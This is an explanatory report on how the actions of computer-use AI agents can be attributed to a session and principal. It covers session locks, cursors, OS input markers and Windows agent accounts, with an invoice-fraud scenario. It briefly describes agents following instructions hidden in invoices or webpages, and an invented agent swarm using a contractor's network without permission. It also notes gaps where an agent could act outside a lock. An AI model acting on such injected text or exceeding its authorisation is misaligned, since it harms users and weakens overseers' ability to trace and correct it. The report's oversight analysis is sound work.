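# Identifying which AI agent controls a computer-use session, and why attribution matters for oversight

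## What has to be identified when software uses a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It reads the screen, or the structure of buttons and fields behind it, and sends clicks and keystrokes, so it can use programs not designed for automation. Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the person or organisation behind that agent.

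In office work, an account belonged to an employee, so an entry under that account was long good evidence of what the employee had done. Once agents work under the same login, the login alone can't establish which system was responsible for an action or under whose authority it was acting. Investigators must establish both when an agent causes harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI.

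### The computer-use loop

Agents of this kind repeatedly observe the screen, choose an action and execute it. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, *Computer use tool*, describes the steps. A developer's application sends the model a task, such as saving a picture to the desktop, and gives it access to 17 operations, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming. The model replies with a request, such as a left click at the coordinates 512, 742. The application performs the click on a computer it controls and returns the result, usually with a fresh screenshot, and the model requests the next action. The loop ends when the model replies with text alone. The model may also request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The application then runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

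The model never connects to the computer directly. Every click therefore involves two pieces of software, the model that chose it and the application that executed it, which may belong to different companies. Each request from the model has an identifier, which the application must send back with the result. This identifier matches requests to results, but the application does not pass it to the program that receives the click.

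Where the loop runs also matters. Anthropic's sample set-up runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own virtual display, and the company advises developers to keep login details away from the model. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to a feature of its Codex application, describes an agent that runs on the person's own Mac and can work in the background while the person does something else. In a browser, that agent can use pages where the person is already signed in, and OpenAI cautions that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the person's account.

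A program that uses an application programming interface (API), a channel for structured requests between programs, normally presents a credential, such as a key or token, that the service issued to it. The service can log or withdraw that credential without affecting the person's own login. An agent in a signed-in browser needs no such credential, because the browser attaches the person's login to every request, whether the person or the agent made it. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that agents working through the user interface bypass API-based controls altogether and that a service can hardly distinguish their actions from the user's.

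An API does not guarantee attribution either. South points out that services often log a call an agent makes for a user exactly as they log the user's own calls. A credential that names both the agent and the user distinguishes their calls, and an API only makes such a credential easier to use.

### Agent, session, account and principal

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness, which runs the loop and turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold, which adds tools and memory. A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own context and history. Reid and colleagues use "instance" for much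 the same thing, and they treat two instances as distinct even when both run from the same specification.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task into parts and starts other agents, called subagents, to do them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

An account is the identity under which a service admits a user and records what the user does. A computer-use session usually involves two accounts, one on the website or program where the action takes effect and a customer account with the model provider, the company that hosts the model and logs calls to it. An investigator who has found one account may have no way to find the other.

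Identifying one of these does not identify the others. One model runs many sessions for many customers at once, so its name identifies neither the run nor the person behind it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A household's Claude agent makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later, federal investigators report that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The activity is traced to something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, and nobody claims it. The story is set in 2030, but swarms of this size already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 subagents.

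One agent may also combine several models. A session may use a person's accounts on several websites, and several sessions may use the same account. Identifying the orchestrator doesn't establish which of its subagents acted, and a subagent can keep running after someone has shut the orchestrator down. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend identifiers specific enough to distinguish otherwise identical agents and subagents, because these would all share an identifier for the product or the model.

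### Four questions in "who did it?"

The question "who did it?" can mean who performed the action, who authorised it, what caused it, or who must answer for it. When a person works alone at a keyboard, that person is often the answer to all four, but when an agent uses the computer, the answers differ.

The performer is the session that issued the click or keystroke. An investigator can identify it from records without deciding who was at fault.

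Authorisation is the grant of authority behind an action. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, authority passes from user to orchestrator to subagent to tool, and should narrow at each step. This can fail through what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it to act, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. The second agent then does something it is technically able to do but that no principal has authorised.

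Text written by a stranger can also cause a click. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in a webpage or an image, even against the user's instructions. Reid and colleagues list three ways a search for the cause can fail: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better identification of who or what performed each action helps most when the record is incomplete and does little when no single step was decisive.

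People's judgements about who caused an incident depend on more than who acted. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged how much a human and an AI system each caused the hacking of bank accounts for money. One gave the instruction and the other did the hacking, and the researchers swapped the roles. When the instruction spelled out the hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause in either role. When the instruction was only to make money and the other party chose to hack, they rated whichever party hacked as more of a cause. A manager's impression of who caused an incident may therefore depend on how specific the instructions were and whether a human was involved at all.

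Who must answer for an action depends on law and organisation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents that separates ownership from delegation. Ownership ties the agent to a responsible human, while delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. Under this system, an agent that acts after its delegation expires has no authority, but it still has an owner.

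Who answers for an action still depends on the earlier questions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, requires two links that others can verify independently, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legal principal. Arbel and colleagues explain that the first link is necessary because anyone who confuses two agents may blame one agent's principal for the other's action. The principal must be identified before liability can be decided, but the law may still find that the principal is not liable.

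### The accountability gap

People harmed by an agent can often see what happened to them but can't identify the session or account responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this as an accountability gap and finds it in innocent cases, such as a misconfigured or hijacked agent, as well as in deliberate scams and attacks. On a desktop, the gap has two common sources.

When software uses a person's own login, its actions can't be distinguished from that person's. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to register agents in their identity systems as separate actors and to keep them from using the credentials of whoever they act for. This is sound advice for systems the organisation runs itself, but on another company's website it works only if the site offers a separate login for the agent. An employee who switches on an agent in a browser may also not have thought about accounts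 at all.

The other source is an account that several agents share, so that they can't be told apart. It may be a person's login or a service account, which is set up for software. Reid and colleagues describe service accounts that serve several principals or belong to none, and agents that work for several people while nobody records who set which task. If a firm moves all its agents to one new login, its logs will show that an agent made a change, but not which agent or for whom.

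Opinions differ on how hard the gap is to close. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, holds that once one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production system can establish who authorised the final action or who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues regard the failure to trace an agent to its principal within one organisation as a gap in controls that mature standards can already close. The two views differ largely because Reid and colleagues are discussing an organisation that governs every agent involved, whereas *AI Identity* asks for cryptographic proof of authority three or four steps down a chain. The claim in *AI Identity* also needs some qualification. *Bounded Agents* notes that an existing standard for access tokens can record a chain of acting parties, although it does not reduce their authority at each step. None of this helps much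 with an agent in a signed-in browser, where the website belongs to someone else and the agent presents no token of its own.

### The change at 14:07

Suppose a bookkeeper for a small firm has an agent on their computer that handles supplier invoices with the help of two subagents. One subagent reads incoming invoices and the other keeps the supplier records up to date. The bookkeeper has also installed a second company's agent on the same computer to match payments against bank statements. The bookkeeper and all the agents use the bookkeeper's login to an accounting website. At 14:07 a supplier's bank details change, and the next payment will go to the new account.

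There are five possible performers on that computer:

| Possible performer | How the change could have come about |
|---|---|
| The person | Typed in new details from a supplier's email |
| The first agent (orchestrator) | Made the correction itself instead of assigning it |
| The invoice subagent | Followed an instruction hidden in an invoice |
| The records subagent | Entered a number that the invoice subagent had passed on |
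| The second company's agent | "Corrected" the supplier's record to fit a bank statement |

The logs of real accounting products give a good idea of what the imaginary website would record. Sage Intacct's *Field by field descriptions* lists the columns of that product's audit trail: the date and time, the action, the ID of the user who made the change, the source, the field, and its contents before and after. The entry for 14:07 would therefore be the same for all five candidates. It would show a modified supplier record, the person's user ID, the old and new bank details, and "User interface" as the source.

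The source column does narrow the search, since Sage Intacct uses other labels for changes made through its API, file imports and automated jobs. Other products make similar distinctions. *Understanding the Context for Changes*, a help page for Oracle's NetSuite software, distinguishes changes made through the user interface from those made through web services or scripts. Intuit's QuickBooks labels changes made by a connected third-party app "System Administration", as it does recurring transactions that the software adds automatically. These categories describe how a change was entered. A computer-use agent works through the user interface, as people do, so its changes are put in the same category as theirs.

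Even this evidence is incomplete. Sage Intacct does not track field changes for every event on every record, and recent changes may take up to two hours to appear. Its columns also don't show the device or program used, so the entry alone could not rule out someone using the same login on another computer.

If the records subagent entered the new number, it is the performer. The cause may be a forged invoice that the other subagent read and treated as genuine. If the person had asked only for invoices to be entered in the books, it is doubtful that anyone authorised a change of bank details. Whether the person, the firm or a software supplier is responsible for the loss depends on contracts and law. The log still contains the old details, so the person can reverse the change before the payment goes out. To prevent a repeat, the person has to know which of the four sessions to stop, or stop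 them all.

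## How desktop apps show and limit which agent has control

The accounting website can't distinguish between the bookkeeper's agents, but the software that carries out their clicks could show the person at the desk which session is acting. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built controls into such software. Most of these controls keep agents from interfering with the user or each other, and they help with attribution mainly as a side effect.

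### One Claude session at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs in a desktop app or in a terminal (a window for typed commands). On a Mac it can also operate other programs through the screen, but only one session may do so at a time. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's guide to the terminal version, describes the lock that enforces this limit.

Suppose a developer has two sessions open, one testing a calendar app and the other a photo editor. The calendar session takes the lock with its first computer-use action. When the photo session then tries to click something, the click fails with an error that names the calendar session as the lock holder. The calendar session keeps the lock after its test finishes, so the developer must exit that session before the photo session can use the screen. If the calendar session crashes, Claude Code releases the lock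 once it detects that the process has stopped.

The lock helps narrow down who made a change. While the calendar session holds it, the photo session can't be using the screen. But the calendar session may still hold the lock an hour after finishing its work, and Anthropic does not describe any block on the person's own mouse and keyboard. The holder's name appears only when a second session tries to take control, and the guide mentions no history of earlier holders that an investigator could check later.

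In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic wrote that a session held the lock while it was actively using the computer and released it when the user pressed Esc. Now Esc stops the work, but the session keeps the lock until it exits. The lock therefore passes between sessions less often, which makes it easier to establish which session held it at a given minute, but holding it is now weaker evidence that the session was doing anything.

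macOS also notifies the user the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn (the work that follows one message from the user). The notification reads "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop," and another appears when Claude is done. Pressing Esc in any program stops the current action. Claude Code intercepts the key press, so malicious text on the screen can't use Esc to dismiss a dialog box.

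The notice names the product but not the session, so a developer with two terminals open has to look at them to see which one is in control. Claude Code makes this fairly easy because it hides other apps during the turn but leaves the terminal visible. It also excludes the terminal from the screenshots it sends to the model.

### Permission for each app

Before either company's agent can operate a Mac, the user must grant its software two macOS permissions: Accessibility, to click and type, and Screen Recording, to see the screen. The software then requests separate approval for each program before the agent uses it.

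Claude Code's prompt lists the apps, any extra permissions such as access to the clipboard, and how many other apps it will hide. An approval normally lasts for the session, but it lasts only 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch, which lets people send Claude tasks from their phones, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application* reference. Codex also asks about each app, but the user can choose "Always allow" to let it use that app in future tasks without asking. The user can withdraw that permission in the settings.

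These approvals help identify who authorised an action. If the bookkeeper approves an accounting program for one Claude session, the approval applies only to that session. "Always allow" in Codex covers any later Codex task, so it shows only that the person once trusted Codex with the program. Neither approval means the person agreed to a particular change, such as new bank details for a supplier.

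A missing approval doesn't prove that an agent had no effect on an app either. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its office-work agent, gives the example of a link in an email. If Claude clicks the link, it may open in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Some links do something as soon as they open, such as confirming a request, so an agent could cause a change in a program it had no permission to use.

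Claude Code also limits what its agent may do in an approved app. The agent can click but not type in terminals and code editors, and it can only view browsers and trading platforms. The user can't change these limits. The bookkeeper's accounting software is a website, so to work on it under the bookkeeper's existing login, Claude would use a separate browser extension, Claude in Chrome. Anthropic describes the lock as applying to computer-use actions and lists the extension as a different tool. One Claude session could therefore probably edit a supplier's record in Chrome while another held the lock, and an investigator who relied on the lock to identify the session would suspect the wrong one.

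Codex's computer-use feature can't automate terminal apps or Codex itself, authenticate as an administrator, or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. If one of those prompts was approved, the feature probably didn't do it.

### Codex's separate cursors

OpenAI took a different approach to sharing a Mac. Its April announcement, *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), said Codex could click and type with its own cursor. The company also said several agents could work in parallel without interfering with the person's work in other apps.

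The separation only holds between apps. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* says that the agent takes control of the app it is operating, and advises anyone who wants to keep browsing to have Codex use a different browser. If the person and the agent use separate apps, the app where a change appeared is good evidence of who made it. The evidence is weaker for changes made on a website, because the site may record both browsers under one account.

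The extra cursor shows a person watching the screen that software is at work, but not which session the cursor belongs to. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a review written the day after the release, describes a cursor that wiggles while the model is thinking and takes its colour from the desktop wallpaper. Two sessions on the same desktop would presumably have similarly coloured cursors.

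The person also cannot count sessions by counting cursors, because one request can produce several. When the reviewer asked Codex to summarise updates from Slack, a social media app and a news reader, it used parallel cursors to scroll and click through all three. A person who saw three cursors could not have known whether they belonged to one task or three.

The product's name has also become less certain. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* notes that Codex has since become part of the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* calls the agent that operates desktop apps simply ChatGPT. Someone comparing an old notice with a new one may think they refer to two different products.

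Codex gained computer use on Windows in May 2026, but it has no separate cursor there. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* reports that it moves the ordinary pointer, types, and takes over the foreground while a task runs. Codex can't work in the background while the person uses the same desktop. This makes the agent hard to miss, but if the person also moves the mouse, an observer can't tell from the pointer which of them clicked.

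KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, suggests running Codex in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop, to avoid interruptions. This would also help with attribution, because if the person stays out of the virtual machine and only one agent runs there, every click on that desktop comes from that agent.

### Using a locked Mac

Codex can also work on a Mac while its owner is away and the screen is locked. The owner must turn this feature on, and Codex then installs an add-on to the Mac's unlocking process. When the owner sends a task from another device, such as a phone, and it needs an app, Codex checks that the unlock request belongs to an active task. It then briefly unlocks the Mac and covers every display.

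MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes an image OpenAI posted of the cover, which reads "Codex is Using Your Mac" and has a prompt to press a key or click to unlock the computer. According to OpenAI, Codex locks the Mac again when it detects local keyboard or pointer input. It then won't unlock the Mac automatically until the owner has unlocked it manually.

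This design separates agent from person more firmly than the others. Touching the keyboard ends the agent's access, so a change made while the cover was up is very unlikely to have come from someone at the desk. Other software is harder to rule out. The feature doesn't let other programs unlock the Mac, but OpenAI doesn't explain what another company's agent could do if it was already running when Codex unlocked the Mac. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether clicks and keystrokes generated by software would count as local input and trigger the lock.

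### Claude in the background

Claude gained a background mode for the Mac in September 2026, as Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported at its launch. The mode is the default on macOS 15 and later. Claude works in background windows, leaves the pointer and keyboard to the person, and generally waits while the person is typing. It asks for permission the first time in a session that a task needs the full screen. Users can return to the older arrangement by selecting "Full control" in the settings.

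Anthropic's documentation doesn't say whether the lock still applies in this mode. The help page on background work doesn't mention the lock, and the terminal guide describes the lock without mentioning background work. The lock may still apply, since Anthropic says the terminal and desktop versions share the same computer-use engine and doesn't list the lock among their differences. Anthropic also doesn't promise, as OpenAI does, that several agents can operate the Mac at once. But a lock is most useful when sessions would otherwise compete for one pointer, so Anthropic may have relaxed it for sessions that don't use the pointer. A user with two Claude sessions in the background therefore can't be sure that only one of them can act.

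The help page describes permission requests for a new app or for the full screen, but it doesn't mention a notification that Claude has started work in the background, so it is unclear whether users get one. It says users can stop Claude at any point but doesn't explain whether Esc still does this. A global Esc key makes sense in the foreground because the person has handed over the screen. But someone editing a spreadsheet while Claude works in the background may press Esc to leave a cell. If that also stopped Claude, people would keep stopping it by accident, and if it didn't, they would need another quick way to stop it.

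### Names for sessions and subagents

Neither company documents a label that puts the name of a session or subagent on a cursor or on the window an agent is operating. What a person can learn by watching the screen therefore depends on the design:

| Design | Agent or person? | Which session? | Which subagent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the foreground | The notice shows that Claude is active, but the person may be too | The lock leaves one Claude Code session | Not shown |
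| Claude in the background | No marker documented | Unclear, since the lock may not apply | Not shown |
| Codex on a Mac | Separate cursor, where the person can see it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Codex on Windows | Shared pointer | Not shown | Not shown |
| Codex on a locked Mac | Local input ends the agent's access | Not shown | Not shown |

The last column is the same throughout because the controls apply to a whole product or session. Claude's lock belongs to a session, and subagents run inside that session. If two subagents of the same session could both use the screen, the lock would not distinguish between them, and the error shown to another session trying to use the screen would name only the session they share.

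The agent's own app does name sessions. Claude's desktop app lists them by title in a sidebar and puts a "Dispatch" badge on those that came from Dispatch. A tasks pane lists the subagents and other background work in the current session, and the user can click an entry to read its output or stop it. Sessions can also send each other messages, and the app shows each message as a card with the sending session's title and a link back to it. If a message from one session prompts another to click, the lock would identify the session that clicked, and the card would link to the one that prompted it.

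A person who sees a wrong click must still work out which of these entries it came from, and the list may be incomplete. When a user asks Claude in the desktop app what the other sessions are doing, it reports only on sessions that the app runs. Anthropic gives the example of someone with nine sessions open in terminals and two in the desktop app. If that person asks from one of the desktop sessions, Claude reports only the other desktop session, even though any of the nine terminal sessions could be the one using the screen.

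A small tag beside each cursor, with the name of the session and subagent, would make it much easier for someone watching to tell which agent has control. The software that draws the cursor already has to connect it to its task. The tag would not help when the window is out of sight, and investigators could not use it later unless the app also stored it.

### Agents from different companies

Anthropic calls its lock a lock file, which is usually a small file that a program creates to signal that it is using something. Other programs stay away only if their developers wrote them to check for the file and respect it. Claude Code checks for its own lock, but OpenAI has no obligation to make Codex check for it, and neither company documents an agreement to do so.

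macOS does not reserve control of the computer for one app. A user can give the Accessibility permission to several apps, and each of them can then send clicks. If the bookkeeper used an accounting program installed on the Mac, the first company's agent could hold its lock all afternoon while the second company's agent edited supplier records in the same program. The lock would rule out the first company's other sessions as the source of those edits, but not the second company's agent.

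Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, may be able to work outside Anthropic's lock. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) presents an open-source driver that lets any agent, including Claude Code and Codex, operate Mac apps in the background without moving the user's cursor. A Claude Code session that used the driver would control apps through third-party software instead of Anthropic's built-in computer-use tool, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its lock covers such software. Bonacci published the article on the website of Cua, which develops the driver, so its performance claims need independent testing, but this possible gap in the lock's coverage doesn't depend on them.

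A lock that applied to every agent would have to come from the operating system or from an agreement among the companies that make agents. A single lock for the whole desktop would also stop several agents from working at once, which OpenAI advertises as a feature. A shared list of which agent is operating which window would be enough for attribution. It would show the person which agent made each click and still let agents work in parallel.

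### What background work hides

When an agent works in the foreground, the person usually has to stop using the computer. Claude hides the other windows, or Codex on Windows takes the pointer, and the agent has most of the control for a few minutes. Although nobody designed this as a record, it is useful evidence, because anyone who later knows when the agent was working can guess that it made the changes from those minutes.

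When an agent works in the background, the time of a change no longer shows who made it. The bookkeeper can be typing in one window at 14:07 while an agent saves a form in another. The MacStories reviewer answered email while Codex worked through the three apps, and another task was still running after six hours. The person would learn very little about any particular click from a notification at the start of a task that long. A separate cursor doesn't help either if it is moving in a window hidden behind the person's own work.

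Foreground work was good evidence only when someone saw it or remembered when the agent had been running, which limits what is lost when agents work in the background. Background work also makes one kind of accident less likely, because the agent's input is separate from the person's. When they share a pointer and a keyboard, the person's typing can land in a form that the agent has just opened and cause a change that neither intended.

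When a mistake would be serious, users can restore some of the separation themselves. They can switch Claude to "Full control" and leave the computer alone until it finishes, or give Codex a browser they never use. Either way, they lose some of the convenience of background work and still have to record which agent was running and when.

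## What the operating system records about the source of an action

Every click on a desktop passes through the operating system, whichever company's agent sent it. Anthropic's lock and OpenAI's cursors cover only their own products, so the operating system is the natural place to distinguish agents from different companies. It can attach information about the sender to each click, a decades-old method that reveals little about agents. It can also run each agent under a separate account, which reveals more, but Microsoft has finished only part of the work this requires.

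### From the mouse to the application

An input event is a message that reports a click, a keystroke or a pointer movement to a program. The *EI Protocol documentation* for libei, a Linux library for software-generated input, describes how these events reach applications on a modern Linux desktop. When a person presses a mouse button, the kernel (the core of the operating system) makes the event available through a file that represents the mouse. The compositor, the program that manages the windows on the screen, reads the event and passes it to the right application. Microsoft's developer blog *The Old New Thing* (2005) explains that on Windows, input also reaches the window manager first, and the window manager then decides which window will get it.

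Software creates a synthetic click and passes it to the operating system, which inserts it partway along the path a physical click takes. With libei, the click enters at the compositor and normally follows the same path from there. The compositor can distinguish synthetic clicks from physical ones, but the application that receives them can't.

Software can also send an event broadly or to a single program. On a Mac, Apple's *post(tap:)* function places the event in the event stream, where it travels much like the person's own clicks. If a dialog box opens just before a click arrives, the click may land on the dialog box. Apple's *postToPid(_:)* function sends the event to one running program, identified by its process ID, whatever the person is doing elsewhere. An agent that works in a background window without moving the person's pointer needs a method of this second kind.

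The choice affects what a monitoring program can observe. Apple's *CGEventTapLocation* lists three points on the route where a program can watch events, and mentions a fourth where events reach a particular application. A monitor that watched only the shared part of the route could therefore miss clicks sent straight to the accounting program.

### Markers on Windows, macOS and Linux

On Windows, a program can install a low-level hook, a routine that Windows runs for each mouse event before delivering it. According to Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, the hook receives the pointer's coordinates, details of the button or wheel, a time stamp, a set of flags and a field for additional information. One flag indicates that a process injected the event. Another indicates that this process was running at a lower integrity level, Windows' measure of how much it trusts a program.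 The structure has no dedicated field for the process's name or ID.

An application can also query Windows for the source of an input message. According to Microsoft, the possible results include hardware, injection by another application, and a source that Windows can't identify. The "injected" category again covers every agent on the computer, so it doesn't identify which one sent the input.

The hook runs before Windows chooses which window receives the click, so it can record that a synthetic click occurred at certain coordinates at 14:07, but not that the click pressed "Save" on the accounting website. An investigator would also need a record of what the screen showed at those coordinates at that time.

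macOS offers more detail. Apple's *CGEventField* includes the process ID of the event's source, the user and group IDs under which the source was running, and the process ID of the target. If the bookkeeper's two agents come from different companies, they probably run as different programs, and the source process ID would separate them. It would not necessarily separate two sessions of one agent. When a single app sends the clicks for all its sessions, every click has the same source.

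macOS can also reuse a process ID after the program using it closes, so the ID is useful later only if someone stored the program's name and the time with it.

Apple provides one field that could identify a session or even a subagent. The software that sends an event can attach up to 64 bits of its own data, which is enough for a session number. Apple gives these bits no fixed meaning, so an investigator would have to know the developer's numbering scheme and trust the developer's software to apply it correctly.

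What Linux records about the source of an action depends on the desktop's display system. The older system, X, has an extension for synthetic input called XTEST. The developers of libei, an input library meant mainly for the newer system, Wayland, consider XTEST unable to usefully separate synthetic input from ordinary input. libei gives each program that wants to send input its own virtual mouse and keyboard, so Wayland's compositor can always identify which program is sending. The compositor could display a warning in the task bar while synthetic input is active, discard that input when a password prompt is open, or pause it when the screen is locked.

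This is close to the shared list of agents and windows that Anthropic's and OpenAI's apps lack, because it would cover both companies' agents. But the compositor also needs a reliable name for each program. libei's developers consider this unfinished, and the simplest solution they mention is for each program to supply its own name. They also describe a prototype in which older X programs send synthetic input through a translation layer called Xwayland. The compositor would then treat Xwayland as the sender and might not be able to tell which program made a click.

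Browsers also mark each event with a property called isTrusted, which a web page can check. JetBrains' reference page *isTrusted* defines the value as true when the browser generated the event and false when a script dispatched it. *Event:isTrusted 属性*, from the Chinese edition of MDN Web Docs, uses an older wording in which the value depends on whether a user's action produced the event. A reader could take that to mean that a true value proves a person was present. The newer wording is more careful, because the browser can generate an event without anyone touching the mouse.

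### What remains in a log

A program reads all these markers while it is handling an event, and they are lost unless a program saves them at the time. Microsoft, Apple and libei's developers do not describe them as entries in a log that an investigator can open later.

To save them, the firm would have to install a recorder before anything went wrong. A recorder that uses a Windows hook has at most one second to handle each event, and Microsoft advises developers to pass the work to another part of the program and return immediately. For most monitoring, Microsoft instead recommends raw input, which doesn't hold up the event. A recorder that covered the keyboard would also capture passwords and private messages, so a small firm has good reason not to run one all day.

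The browser's isTrusted marker has the same weakness. The page's code can read it, but the value doesn't reach the website's server unless that code sends it. The audit trail that Sage Intacct describes has no column for isTrusted or for any marker from the operating system.

Even a complete recording would not reliably show whether a person or an AI agent acted. The injected flag can show that software sent a click, but that software may not be an AI agent. libei's developers give the example of Synergy, a program that forwards input from one computer to another, so a synthetic click may come from a person using a real mouse on a different machine. Some automation tools also produce input that applications accept as genuine, so a missing marker is weak evidence that a person clicked.

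The markers can still help answer narrow questions. Suppose the bookkeeper denies making the change, and a recording contains an injected click on the "Save" button at 14:07. The click supports the bookkeeper's account, provided that nobody was using the computer remotely, but it does not show which of the four agent sessions was responsible. The macOS process ID or the libei connection could narrow the four to the first company's three sessions or the second company's one. The operating system usually cannot narrow them further, because it has no record of how a program divides its work among sessions.

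### Separate accounts on Windows

Apple's event fields include the user ID of the source, but this doesn't distinguish between agents that all run under the bookkeeper's account. If each agent had its own account, the user ID would differ for each agent, as would the recorded owner of the programs it started and the files it created. Those ownership records often remain available long after the click. An agent's software also can't change the account it runs under as easily as it can choose a session number.

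Microsoft began building agent accounts for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent and the applications it operates run under a standard account separate from the logged-on user's, which distinguishes the agent's work from the user's. The user can share files with the agent's account much as they would with another user of the same computer.

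Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a contained space where the agent works on its own desktop while the person continues to use the ordinary one. The workspace currently runs as a separate Windows session, which is the set of programs running for one logged-on account and may contain several agent sessions. Each agent has its own account, workspace and permissions, so access granted to one agent does not automatically extend to another.

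Windows treats the agent as another user, which causes a known fault in the preview. A person who tries to shut down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation may get a warning that someone else is still using the PC and could lose unsaved work. Some business users have also found profiles for agent accounts left in the Windows users folder after a conversation ended. These profiles might help an investigator establish that an agent had used the computer, but Microsoft regards them as a fault and is working on a fix to remove them.

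The two accounts are not completely separate, because an agent can request access to six of the person's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview builds, Windows asks for consent by default, and the person can choose to always allow access, decide each time or refuse. Suppose the invoice subagent saves an incorrect list of new bank details in Documents, and the bookkeeper, believing the list is correct, uploads it to the accounting website. The bookkeeper performed the upload from their own account, but the mistake began in the agent's workspace. If the file still exists, an investigator could use its recorded owner to trace it to the agent.

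Microsoft's plans for recording agent actions go further than what it documents as available. Its stated goals are that people can observe an agent's actions and distinguish them from a user's, and that Windows "should be able" to check those actions against a tamper-evident log, which would show later alterations. Microsoft (2025) calls the agent workspace auditable, but the company does not describe such a log as a working part of the preview.

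Agent workspace is also still a preview, according to Microsoft's documentation. The company began rolling it out in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The setting is off by default, only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. A bookkeeper who uses agents from two companies other than Microsoft on an ordinary copy of Windows can't assume that this protection exists.

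### Execution containers

Microsoft has since introduced a broader system for confining agents, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it released as an early preview on 2 June (Microsoft, 2026). A developer specifies which files and network addresses an agent may use, and the operating system enforces those limits. Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October (ilSoftware, *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*).

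MXC offers several kinds of container, which differ in how much they help with attribution. A process container is a lightweight enclosure for code an agent has written or a tool it runs. A session container, available only on Windows, is better suited to computer use. It has its own account, desktop and clipboard, so an agent can work with applications for a long time without disturbing the person, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Earlier in the year, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, with further capabilities to follow.

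MXC's reports are of little use for tracing clicks. They record attempts at forbidden operations, which the system blocks in one mode and allows in another. According to Clubic, the reports are available only for process containers on Windows, and not for session containers, where a computer-use agent would most likely work. They are also meant for adjusting permissions. They wouldn't record a click on "Save" in a website the agent was allowed to use, because that isn't a forbidden operation.

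An agent product may run its code in an MXC container and still click on the shared desktop, so support for MXC doesn't mean that its clicks come from a separate account either. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex among the compatible tools and Anthropic among the developers whose support is still planned. But OpenAI spoke of using MXC to generate and execute code, and Codex's computer-use feature on Windows moved the user's own pointer when it launched in May.

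Microsoft separates containment from identity. Its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes MXC as the containment layer and says Windows will "soon" use Microsoft Entra, the service organisations use to manage their accounts, to help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. So although the containers have shipped, the part of the system that matters most for attribution is still to come.

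For agents that need to stay in the person's own Windows session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a plan to tag the processes an agent starts, and the access tokens they use, so that administrators can attribute them. This could work well for a programming agent, whose commands start new processes, but it looks weaker for computer use. If the bookkeeper opened the browser in the morning and an agent clicks in it at 14:07, the agent did not start the browser process, so it is unclear whether the tag would cover what the agent does there.

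### A borrowed cloud PC

Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a different computer, called a Cloud PC, which is a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres. An agent takes a Cloud PC from a shared pool, uses it for one task and returns it. Microsoft moved the product from preview to general availability in the week of 1 June 2026.

Microsoft divides the process into five stages:

1. **Prepare.** Administrators set up a pool of Cloud PCs and decide which agents may use it.
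2. **Acquire.** The service reserves one machine for a particular caller and session.
3. **Connect.** The agent signs in through Entra, which checks its identity and the condition of the machine.
4. **Act.** The agent operates the machine, and a person may watch.
5. **Release.** The service destroys the agent's credentials, restores the machine to its original state and completes the audit logs.

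Microsoft ties an agent's identity to the session because a different agent may be using the same machine an hour later, which would make the machine's name poor evidence of which agent acted. Each agent has its own user identity in Entra, separate from any employee's, and must authenticate again for every connection. No person uses these machines for their own work. If the firm follows the design, a click on one of them came from whichever agent had checked it out at the time, and an investigator can establish that without a marker on the click.

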